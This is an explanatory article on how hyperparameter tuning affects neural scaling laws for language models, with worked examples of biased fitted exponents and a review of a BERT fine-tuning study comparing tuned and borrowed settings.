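# Hyperparameter tuning and the reliability of neural scaling laws

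## What scaling laws are and why tuning matters to them

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computing power used in training. Researchers find such laws by training a series of small networks, measuring their errors and fitting a curve, which they can extend to forecast the performance of larger networks. A company that plans to use months of computing time to train one large language model can first train a few dozen small ones and choose the large model's size from the curve. Researchers also use the curves to compare training methods without running each of them at full scale.

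The forecast can be no more reliable than the small runs behind it, and those runs depend on settings called hyperparameters, such as how much the training algorithm adjusts the model at each step. Searching for good values is called tuning. Several groups argue that scaling laws are smooth and predictive only when researchers tune hyperparameters at every model size. Two influential scaling laws, published in 2020 and 2022, led to contradictory recommendations about how large to build models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the contradiction to tuning.

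### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because text isn't fully predictable.

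Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. N stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual estimate. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working backward through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole run

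C ≈ 6ND.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this estimate against a detailed count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found that they agreed to within about ten percent. Authors differ over whether N should include the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one.

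### The formula and its consequences

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and summarized their final losses with the formula that most later work uses:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, meaning a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text. These two penalties make up the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all five constants to data and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

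With these values, a model of 70 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens should reach 1.69 + 0.87 + 1.13 = 3.69 nats. Chinchilla, the large model the same team built to test its predictions, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that size, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats. Increasing both parameters and tokens a thousandfold takes a million times more compute and cuts the reducible loss from 2.00 to 0.25.

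Now fix the budget C. A bigger model leaves fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

Raising N shrinks the middle term and increases the last one. The best size is where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

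Put these back into the formula and both penalties turn out to be proportional to the same power of compute:

L* − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The best model size and the best reducible loss are both power laws in compute, but with different exponents. The allocation exponent, a = β/(α+β), gives the growth rate of the best model size with the budget. The loss exponents (α, β and the compute version αβ/(α+β)) give the rate at which the reducible loss falls. One can change without the other. If α = β = 0.2, then a is 0.5 and the loss exponent for compute is 0.1. If α = β = 0.5, then a is still 0.5, but the loss exponent for compute is 0.25, so the reducible loss falls much faster as compute grows.

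With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the loss exponent for compute is about 0.15, so ten times more compute removes roughly 30 percent of the reducible loss. The allocation exponent is about 0.45. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that α and β are close enough that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the allocation exponent at 0.73, which means spending most of any new compute on larger models.

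The formula is a convenient function that fits the data, not a law like those in physics, and it has known limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) refitted it to Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs. The formula described the full set well, but when it was fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

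### What the hyperparameters do

At each training update, the algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, and moves the parameters some distance that way. The learning rate sets the distance. If it is too low, the tokens run out before the model has learned much. If it is too high, the updates overshoot, and the loss may climb and never come back down, which is called divergence. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed a lower learning rate to avoid divergence.

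The learning rate usually follows a schedule over a run. During warmup, at the start, it rises from near zero because large steps are riskiest while the parameters are still close to random. Most schedules then lower the rate, often along a cosine curve, so that later updates make finer corrections. The schedule has to suit the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably when the cosine curve was set to span over 25 percent more updates than the run contained. A fixed-length warmup causes problems in short runs, because a small model with a small compute budget can use up most of its tokens before the rate has finished rising.

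Batch size is the number of tokens in each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but for a fixed number of tokens it means fewer updates. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs used 524,288 tokens per batch. At that batch size, a model of 5 million parameters training on 100 million tokens would get only about 190 updates.

Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update, which keeps the parameters from growing large. The last setting, β2, belongs to AdamW, a widely used rule for turning gradients into updates, and is unrelated to the exponent β. AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides by the square root of that average, so that parameters with large gradients don't take outsized steps. The average reaches back roughly 20 updates when β2 is 0.95 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Small batches make the squared gradients noisy,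 and Porian and colleagues got poor results from their small-batch runs until they raised β2 above 0.95.

These settings interact, so changing the batch size often means searching for the learning rate again. A configuration is one complete choice of settings. Five settings with four candidate values each give 1,024 configurations. A sweep is a set of runs that tries many configurations at one model size.

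### What the formula describes and what an experiment measures

Many runs with the same model size N and amount of data D end at different losses, even though the notation L(N,D) suggests that N and D determine the loss. Porian and colleagues write in a footnote that L(N,D) is ideally the loss of the best architecture of that size under the best possible training method. In practice they, like everyone else, measure one configuration for each pair of N and D and rely on earlier searches to have made it a good one.

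The ideal version is the tuned frontier: the lowest loss attainable at each N and D over all configurations. What an experiment delivers is

measured loss = tuned frontier + tuning gap + noise.

Tuning can change the loss much more than the random seed does. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the seed moved the loss by about 0.02 nats. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at their smallest compute budgets, but by very little at their largest.

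Scaling curves are fitted to measured losses, each of which is the sum of the best achievable loss and the gap caused by imperfect tuning. If the gap were the same at every model size, the constant term E would absorb it and the exponents would not change. If the gap shrinks as models grow, measured loss falls faster than the best achievable loss, and the fit attributes to scale an improvement that came from the hyperparameters becoming less unsuitable.

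The fit alone often can't show whether this has happened. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fitted their low-compute runs worst, and their fitting method treated those runs as outliers and gave them less weight. To explain the poor fit, they pointed to a slight bend in the true relationship between compute and the best model size. Poor tuning of the small models could have a similar effect on the fit, and the team had taken settings such as learning rate and batch size from existing work and rules of thumb.

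### The claim and where it comes from

Porian and colleagues credit four earlier papers with the view that "smooth, predictable scaling laws emerge when models on all scales are properly tuned", though the four papers support this view to very different degrees. They count their own results as another example and add that tuning is particularly important at smaller scales.

Kaplan and colleagues tuned learning rates, then set them in most runs by a rule of thumb that lowers the rate as N grows. They held the batch size fixed in most runs and corrected for it afterward by calculation. They conceded that they might have missed an important setting, but they concluded that loss depends only very weakly on many architectural and optimization hyperparameters, so the paper is an odd one to cite for the importance of tuning.

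Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, come closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned small pretrained models (trained them further on specific tasks), once with settings tuned separately at each size and once with settings borrowed from a larger model. They concluded that separate tuning at every size is crucial. However, their evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, and most scaling laws describe the original training.

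DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its paper in 2024. Porian and colleagues say that DeepSeek's researchers tuned hyperparameters and fitted formulas that predict the best batch size and learning rate from the compute budget.

The remaining paper, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), describes tuning in the most detail. The team trained 435 models of 10 million to 500 million parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They varied the models' width, depth and number of attention heads, along with batch size and warmup. They kept the learning rate at 0.003 because an extra normalization step inside the attention layers had made their models less sensitive to it. Then they discarded every model that did worse than another trained with similar compute. Most of the models left followed a trend, but those trained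 with between 5.2×10^16 and 5.2×10^17 operations did better than the trend, so the team removed them too. They then picked four models, of 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters, that followed the trend closely, and reused their configurations for all other datasets and ratios of tokens to parameters without further tuning.

A law fitted to just five runs predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent, and the five runs together used 300 times less compute than that model. However, this result supports the claim about tuning less strongly than it appears to. Gadre and colleagues did not fit a law to untuned models for comparison, and choosing four models because they follow a trend can itself produce a smooth curve. The discarded models also complicate the claim. The team hypothesizes that these models did unusually well because their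 batch sizes happened to give them more updates than their neighbors. If that is right, the neighbors' batches were too large and the fitted curve runs somewhat above the tuned frontier, so a law can apparently forecast well even when it is fitted to models that are not fully tuned.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the newest and boldest version of the claim in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that scaling laws appear in small models only on the fully tuned frontier, and that reaching it can take hundreds of hyperparameter configurations per model size, far more than most researchers try.

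### Three claims in one

The statement that scaling laws need tuning bundles together three claims, and each calls for its own test.

1. Tuning makes the law smooth. With good settings, the losses lie close to one curve that also predicts larger runs. To test this, fit a law to the same model sizes after a short search and after a long one, and compare the errors on larger models that played no part in the fit.
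2. Small models are the most sensitive. A given departure from the best settings costs them more loss than it costs large models. The test is to vary the settings over the same range at each size and see how far the loss rises.
3. Untuned sweeps bias the exponents. Here the comparison is between two fitted laws, one from tuned and one from untuned runs at the same sizes.

A scaling law can fit its data closely and still be biased. When Porian and colleagues imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup on a dataset called OpenWebText2, the best model size followed a power law in compute with an allocation exponent of 0.86. The fit had an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. After they corrected the compute count, the warmup and the optimizer settings, the exponent was 0.52 and R² was again 0.998.

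The direction of the bias depends on which models have the larger tuning gap. If small models are worse tuned, the loss seems to fall too fast with scale. But a learning rate that suits a small model can make a large one diverge. If every model in a series uses the same high rate, the large models have the larger gap and the fitted loss exponent is too low.

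## How tuning errors change a fitted exponent

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Four models have 4, 16, 64 and 256 million parameters, and enough training data that only their size limits them. With perfect tuning, their reducible losses are 2.00, 1.74, 1.52 and 1.32 nats. Each fourfold increase in size multiplies the reducible loss by 4^(−0.10), or about 0.87, so the loss exponent is 0.10. A perfectly tuned model with 4.1 billion parameters, 16 times as many as the largest of the four, would have a reducible loss of 1.00.

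Suppose for now that the irreducible loss E is known. Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line with slope −α:

log(L − E) = log A − α·log N

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The table gives the result when poor tuning raises the reducible losses by various percentages.

| Tuning gap at 4M, 16M, 64M, 256M | Measured reducible loss | Fitted exponent | R² | Prediction at 4.1B (truth: 1.00) |
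|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10% | 2.20, 1.92, 1.67, 1.45 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.10 |
| 20, 10, 5, 0% | 2.40, 1.92, 1.59, 1.32 | 0.143 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 0, 5, 10, 20% | 2.00, 1.83, 1.67, 1.58 | 0.057 | 0.986 | 1.34 |
| 5, 20, 0, 10% | 2.10, 2.09, 1.52, 1.45 | 0.103 | 0.850 | 1.07 |

A gap of 10 percent at every size raises the whole line without changing its slope. The error increases the fitted constant A, just as a gap of the same number of nats at every size increases E.

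When the small models have the larger gaps, the fitted exponent is about 0.14 and the forecast reducible loss for the 4.1B model, 0.88, is too low. Reaching that loss would actually take a model about 3.5 times as large. Ivgi and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where running small models with a larger model's settings gave too steep a slope.

When the large models have the larger gaps, the fitted exponent falls to about 0.06. The forecast loss of 1.34 is then worse than the 1.32 that a well-tuned model with 256 million parameters already reaches, so anyone relying on the forecast would conclude that a sixteenfold increase in size would not improve the loss.

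### Bias and scatter

The last three rows of the table contain the same four gaps, 0, 5, 10 and 20 percent, in different orders. Across all 24 ways to assign these gaps to the four model sizes, the fitted exponent averages exactly 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.025. If the gaps fall on the models at random, the error in the exponent is scatter. Any single fit may be off, but the errors don't lean high or low on average, and adding more model sizes shrinks them. If the gap depends on model size, the error is bias, and repeating the experiment or adding sizes between the smallest and the largest gives the same wrong exponent.

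Even randomly placed tuning gaps push the fitted line up, because a gap can only raise a loss. Averaged over the 24 orders, the forecast for the 4.1B model is about 9 percent too high.

The usual measures of fit look better here for the experiment with the less accurate exponent. In the second row, the exponent is off by 0.043 but its standard error is only 0.005, so the true value is almost nine standard errors away. In the last row, the exponent is nearly right but its standard error is 0.031. Standard errors and R² both depend on how far the points lie from the fitted line, and a gap that changes smoothly with size barely increases that distance.

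Tuning errors can change the fitted exponent and still leave every point on a straight line on a log-log plot. If poor tuning multiplies the reducible loss by a factor proportional to N^(−δ), the measured reducible loss is proportional to N^(−(α+δ)), which is still an exact power law but has the wrong exponent. In the example, gaps of 20, 12.9, 6.3 and 0 percent have this effect. The four points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, but the fitted exponent is 0.144.

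Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, found similar patterns in real models. They trained language models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters and searched for the best learning rate at each combination of model size and data. Then they refitted the scaling law without this tuning, using only the runs at a rate of 0.001 (the best for their largest models), only those at 0.002, or only those at 0.004 (the best for their smallest). The resulting laws differed greatly. The fit with the smallest error was the untuned one at 0.001. To the team's surprise, pooling the runs from all learning rates gave nearly the same law as tuning did. A plausible reason is that pooling includes good and bad learning rates at every model size, which mostly adds scatter, whereas a single fixed rate suits the models less well toward one end of the size range.

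Errors in the model sizes show the same split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and refitted the law. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed A but barely changed α. Stretching or compressing the range of sizes smoothly changed α in inverse proportion to the stretch. Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty but also lowered α a little.

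A researcher might notice a biased exponent by inspecting the residuals, the differences between the measured losses and the fitted curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends this check. A systematic pattern in the residuals may point to a problem with optimization. The check helps if the gap bends the curve, but in the second row of the table no point is more than 1.6 percent off the line, and four points are too few to tell a slight bend from noise.

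Testing the forecast on a larger model is a stronger check. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) recommends judging a law this way, and gives a case where the exponent that best fitted the available points was 0.24 while a more accurate estimate was 0.40. Such a test would reveal tuning gaps that shrink with size. A gap can't fall below zero, so larger models eventually stop gaining from better-suited settings, and their losses end up above the fitted line. Gaps that grow with size are harder to detect, because a larger test model trained with the same unsuitable settings may continue the trend. The forecast then succeeds, although the law describes poorly tuned models.

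The analysis above assumes that the tuned frontier is a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) suggests that perfect tuning at each size, including the choice of training algorithm, might in principle remove the power law in N, since small models often perform poorly because they are hard to train rather than because they lack capacity. The tuning gap could then be part of what produces the power law. This suggestion is speculative and the paper doesn't test it, but it means that a straight line is weak evidence of good tuning.

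### Why the smallest and largest models matter most

Lourie and colleagues use a standard result from linear regression to show how far an error at one size moves the forecast. Let K be the number of model sizes, u_j the logarithm of the j-th size, ū the average of these logarithms and u* the logarithm of the size to be predicted. S_uu is the sum of the squared distances (u_j − ū)². The predicted log loss is a weighted sum of the measured log losses, and the weight on the j-th one, called its leverage, is

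h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S_uu.

An error of ε in the j-th log loss changes the predicted log loss by exactly h_j·ε.

An error in one point affects the fitted line in two ways, which correspond to the two parts of the formula. The line always passes through the average of the points, and raising one point raises that average by 1/K of the error, wherever the point is. The error also tilts the line in proportion to the point's distance from the center, and the effect of the tilt at the target grows with the target's distance from the center. Errors in the smallest and largest models therefore tilt the line most, and an error at the exact center doesn't tilt it.

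The example measures size in fourfold steps, so the four models are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the 4.1B model is at 6. This gives ū = 2.5 and S_uu = 5. The next table shows what happens if just one model has a gap of 10 percent.

| Model with the gap | Leverage on the 4.1B forecast | Fitted exponent | Prediction at 4.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | −0.8 | 0.121 | 0.93 |
| 16M | −0.1 | 0.107 | 0.99 |
| 64M | 0.6 | 0.093 | 1.06 |
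| 256M | 1.3 | 0.079 | 1.13 |

Equal tuning errors at the smallest and largest models change the fitted exponent by the same amount in opposite directions, but the error at the largest model changes the forecast more. Poor tuning there raises the whole fitted line and tilts its far end upward, so the two effects add. Poor tuning at the smallest model also raises the line but tilts its far end downward, so the effects partly cancel. The tilt matters more relative to the rise as the forecast extends farther, so in a very long extrapolation an error at the smallest model changes the forecast nearly as much as one at the largest.

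The leverages also explain the first table. For gaps of 20, 10, 5 and 0 percent, the change in the predicted log loss is

−0.8·ln 1.20 − 0.1·ln 1.10 + 0.6·ln 1.05 + 1.3·ln 1.00 = −0.126,

and e^(−0.126) is 0.88. Most of the error comes from the 4M model.

Dropping that model from the fit, as some researchers do with their smallest models, would help little here. The remaining three models still have gaps of 10, 5 and 0 percent, and they give an exponent of 0.134 and a forecast of 0.91. The 16M model becomes an endpoint, and its leverage goes from −0.1 to about −1.2. Better tuning of the smallest models, whose runs take little compute, reduces the gap itself, which depends on how many configurations a researcher tries at each size.

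### When the irreducible loss is also unknown

Nobody knows E beforehand, so it has to be estimated together with A and α. Leaving it out can distort the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without E, and the two exponents differed by a factor of nearly two.

Guessing E and subtracting it can also distort the fitted exponent. In the example with perfect tuning, a guess 0.2 nats too low gives an exponent of 0.089, and a guess 0.2 nats too high gives 0.114.

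Fitting E along with the other constants avoids having to guess its value but makes the exponent far more sensitive to errors in the losses. Suppose the 4M model's loss is 0.02 nats too high, about as much as Kaplan and colleagues expected from a change of random seed. The exponent then rises from 0.100 to 0.102 if E is known, but to 0.13 if E is fitted by least squares, and the fitted E is about 0.34 nats too high. A steep curve that levels off early and a shallow one that levels off late look almost the same over a 64-fold range of sizes, so a tiny error can shift the fit from one toward the other.

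Tuning gaps have less predictable effects when E is fitted too. Refitting the second row of the first table with E free gives an exponent of 0.22 instead of 0.14 and an E that is 0.62 nats too high, although the curve passes within 0.013 nats of every point. The forecast for the 4.1B model, still measured from the true E, is correct at 1.00, but only because the errors in E and the exponent cancel at that size. At a trillion parameters they no longer cancel, and the forecast is 0.73 when the true value is 0.58. If the gaps are reversed, so that the large models are worse tuned, freeing E raises the exponent from 0.06 to 0.22. This reverses the direction of the bias and makes the forecast worse, at 1.45.

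The rule that badly tuned small models make the exponent too high and badly tuned large ones make it too low holds only when E is fixed near its true value. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of E can be unreliable in real runs too. They fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of E varied wildly, and forecasts for sufficiently large models depended mostly on those estimates.

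### The allocation exponent

Tuning errors can also distort the allocation exponent a. Researchers often estimate it from IsoFLOP curves, each of which plots loss against model size at a fixed compute budget C. The lowest point of each curve gives the best model size N* for that budget, and a is the slope of log N* against log C.

Suppose the best size is 10 million parameters at one budget and 100 million at a budget 100 times larger. Then

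a = log(100M/10M)/log 100 = 0.5.

If poor tuning at the smaller budget moves the apparent best size to 5 million, the exponent becomes log 20/log 100, or 0.65. If poor tuning had halved the apparent best size at both budgets, a would still be 0.5. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same rule in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* for errors from the choice of model sizes along each curve. Those errors change the exponent if they shift the estimated optimum by a proportion that varies with compute, but not if the proportion is constant.

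A fixed warmup can cause this kind of drift. At a given budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so warmup takes up more of its run and its tuning gap is bigger. At small budgets, this moves the low point of the curve toward smaller models. At large budgets, warmup is a minor part of every run and the low point stays where it should be. Porian and colleagues found that this partly explained Kaplan and colleagues' high exponent.

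Small tuning errors can move the optimum because IsoFLOP curves are nearly flat at the bottom. In a test case from Czech and colleagues with α = β = 0.31, for which a is 0.5, a model half the best size has a reducible loss only 2.3 percent above the minimum. That gap is roughly 0.1 nats at this scale. If worse tuning raises the 10M model's loss by more than that relative to the 5M model's, the smaller model looks better.

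Because of this flatness, a wrong exponent also wastes little compute at first. With a = 0.65 instead of 0.5, the recommended model is twice the best size at a budget 100 times beyond the fitted range, which wastes about 14 percent of the compute. At a budget another 100 times larger, the recommended size is 40 billion parameters when 10 billion would be best, and about 44 percent of the compute is wasted.

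## Fine-tuning small transformers with and without tuning at each size

In 2022, Ivgi and colleagues ran a fine-tuning experiment that compared borrowed settings with separately tuned ones. Their models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and resembled BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in words hidden from a text, and developers then fine-tune it for a single job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Models of this kind were widely used in 2022, but the fitted exponents are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison is still relevant to the claim about tuning.

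### The experiment

The eight small models had one to eight layers and between 12,288 and 6.3 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. The team also trained its own version of BERT-Base, with twelve layers and 85 million parameters, and left it out of the fits to test their forecasts.

The team pretrained all the models on Wikipedia text with the same learning rate and batch size. They found that these settings did about as well as tuned ones once a model had stopped improving, though some models took longer to reach that point. The pretraining losses followed power laws with R² above 0.99. So tuning at every size isn't always necessary. If a run can continue until the loss stops falling, a learning rate that is somewhat too low makes training slower but doesn't raise the final loss. Most scaling-law studies fix the number of tokens, so a run may end before the loss stops falling.

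The fit looks near-perfect partly because the team corrected only the runs that missed the curve. Several runs had stopped too early and landed above it, and the team trained them for longer until they reached it.

The team then fine-tuned each model on nine tasks, with five random seeds per task. In the borrowed condition, they used BERT-Base's settings. In the tuned condition, they first experimented with seven settings and found that they could fix all but the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). They then searched a grid of values for these two settings for every pair of model and task.

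For each task, they fitted a straight line to log(1 − score) against log N, where the score is usually the share of correct answers. The fit has no irreducible term, so it implies that a large enough model would make no mistakes.

### Fits with tuned and borrowed settings

The exponents below give the speed at which 1 − score falls with model size, with 95 percent intervals.

| Task | Training examples | R², tuned | R², borrowed | Exponent, tuned | Exponent, borrowed |
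|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (find an answer in a passage) | 87,599 | 0.998 | 0.830 | 0.22 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 98,175 | 0.971 | 0.933 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 104,743 | 0.965 | 0.867 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.08 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 67,349 | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.02 |
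| RACE (multiple-choice reading questions) | 87,866 | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,551 | 0.845 | 0.735 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (as 1.1, but some questions have no answer) | 130,319 | 0.797 | 0.765 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,668 | 0.763 | 0.740 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | 0.749 | 0.838 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |

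SQuAD 1.1 gives the clearest result. The untuned R² of 0.83 in the paper's opening figure is for this task, not for MRPC, which the figure also shows. The difference in exponents matters for forecasts. BERT-Base has 13.5 times as many parameters as the largest of the eight small models. At that size, 1 − score would be 44 percent lower than for the largest small model with an exponent of 0.22, and 54 percent lower with an exponent of 0.30.

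The other tasks support the claim less well. Tuning improved the fit on six of the nine and worsened it on SST-2, RACE and BoolQ. The exponents are more consistent. Borrowed settings gave higher exponents on six tasks and the same exponents to two decimals on the other three. Higher exponents are expected when the small models have the larger tuning gaps. But the intervals for the tuned and borrowed exponents only just touch on SQuAD 1.1 and overlap on every other task. The nine tasks also aren't independent tests, because they all use the same eight pretrained models.

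Ivgi and colleagues suggest trusting a law when R² is at least 0.95, but SST-2 passes that test even with borrowed settings.

### Sensitivity and distance from the tuned size

Ivgi and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to settings chosen for larger models, which suited the smallest models least. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, recommends fine-tuning for two to four epochs at a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005. Ivgi and colleagues observed that smaller models needed more epochs, so a schedule that suits BERT-Base stops them before they have finished learning. The small models may also have needed higher learning rates. When Google released a set of smaller BERT models, its *BERT Miniatures* page listed candidate rates up to 0.0003, six times the top of the original range, though it doesn't record which rates worked best.

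Small models can lose more under borrowed settings because they are more sensitive, or simply because they are farther from the size at which someone tuned the settings. A simple approximation separates the two reasons:

tuning gap ≈ s·d²

Suppose the gap between tuned and untuned results is sd², where d is the number of doublings between the learning rate used and the model's best one, and s is the model's sensitivity. Suppose also that s is the same at every size and that the best learning rate halves with each tenfold increase in parameters. If every model is fine-tuned at the best rate for the 85M-parameter model, the gap is s at 8.5M parameters, 4s at 850,000 and 9s at 85,000. The smallest model has the largest gap even though it is no more sensitive than the others. If every model is instead fine-tuned at the best rate for the smallest one, the order reverses and the 85M model has the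 gap of 9s.

Ivgi and colleagues used large models' settings on small models, but not the reverse. Their results show that using settings from a model of a distant size can distort a scaling law, but not that small models are more sensitive to their settings. Testing that would require trying the same range of settings around each model's own best values, or also using small models' settings on large ones. In pretraining, Lourie and colleagues ran a random search at each size and did find small models more sensitive.

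A newer fine-tuning study shows that sharing one setting across model sizes does little harm when the best setting is nearly the same for each size. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets. They mostly used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The best learning rate was about 0.001 at every size. Using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case, so the shared setting hardly harmed the small models.

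When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the learning rate to 0.003, the larger models failed first. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested from its family, ended up no better than before fine-tuning in all 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. They attribute such failures to larger models having lower best rates, which would put 0.003 further above the best rate for those models. This is hard to reconcile with their own fit, which showed no detectable change in the best rate with size. Larger models may instead be more sensitive to a rate that is too high. Even the smallest model they tested is almost 100 times as large as the largest of Ivgi and colleagues' eight, so we can't tell from these results what happens with a few thousand parameters.

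### Predicting BERT-Base

Ivgi and colleagues used the tuned fits to predict BERT-Base's scores. The last column of this table shows each error recalculated for 1 − score, the quantity they fitted.

| Task | Predicted score | Actual score | Error in score | Error in 1 − score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 0.893 | 0.880 | +1.4% | −11% |
| MNLI | 0.769 | 0.790 | −2.6% | +10% |
| QNLI | 0.917 | 0.905 | +1.3% | −13% |
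| SST-2 | 0.905 | 0.906 | −0.2% | +1% |
| RACE | 0.561 | 0.618 | −9.2% | +15% |
| CoLA | 0.305 | 0.369 | −17.5% | +10% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.685 | 0.776 | −11.7% | +41% |
| MRPC | 0.800 | 0.841 | −4.9% | +26% |
| BoolQ | 0.708 | 0.715 | −0.9% | +2% |

On the four tasks with R² above 0.95, every predicted score was within 3 percent of the actual one. High scores leave little room for large percentage errors, though, and on three of those four tasks the prediction for 1 − score was off by 10 to 13 percent. BoolQ had the worst fit of all, but its prediction was nearly right because most of the models scored close to what they would get by always giving the more common answer.

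According to the paper's own results, BERT-Base did better than seven of the nine predictions, yet the paper calls those seven over-optimistic and suggests that BERT-Base may not have trained for long enough. One likely reason BERT-Base did better is that the smallest models had barely begun to learn some of the tasks. A straight line fitted to both their flat results and the later improvement is too shallow at larger sizes. When Ivgi and colleagues left out the one-layer model, R² rose from 0.916 to 0.974 on RACE and from 0.797 to 0.917 on SQuAD 2.0, and the predictions for both tasks improved. BERT-Base also had a different shape from the eight small models, with twice as much width per layer, which may have helped it.

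The predictions were more useful for choosing between methods. The team pretrained a second set of models to fill in whole groups of words that often occur together, instead of random words. Predictions from the small models correctly identified which version of BERT-Base would do better on seven of the nine tasks, including all four with good fits. Even counting the tuning and fine-tuning for all nine tasks, the small models took 2.5 times less compute than training the large one.

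### Tasks that scale poorly even with tuning

On MRPC, tuning raised R² only from 0.740 to 0.763. Always giving the more common answer scores 68 percent on this task, and only models with at least four layers did significantly better than chance. The models with one to three layers therefore provide almost no information about the slope. The evaluation set has 408 examples, so at 80 percent accuracy the sampling error alone is about two percentage points.

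Ivgi and colleagues suspect that a scaling law fits well only when the task has plenty of fine-tuning data and resembles pretraining. None of the three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples had an R² above 0.85. The fit also depends on the evaluation metric. SQuAD 2.0 has the most training data but fits poorly, with an R² of 0.797. When the team rescored the same models on only the answerable questions, using the SQuAD 1.1 metric, R² rose to 0.915.

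Later work found that irregular scaling is common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. These tests used prompts with a few worked examples and no fine-tuning. As pretraining loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

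Better pretraining settings would probably not fix most of these curves. They plot performance against pretraining loss, so a poorly tuned model has a higher loss but may stay on the same curve. This argument assumes that models with equal loss perform equally well. In their 2026 paper on small models, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence for this, even across different hyperparameters, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. They also attribute the mixed record of downstream laws partly to tuning, because tuning difficulties compound across several training stages. That explanation fits Ivgi and colleagues' experiment better than it fits the 46 prompted tasks, because fine-tuning adds a second set of hyperparameters.

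Some of the irregularity comes from the test itself. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' setup but followed a clean trend in another group's. The two setups differed in model architecture, prompts and number of answer choices.

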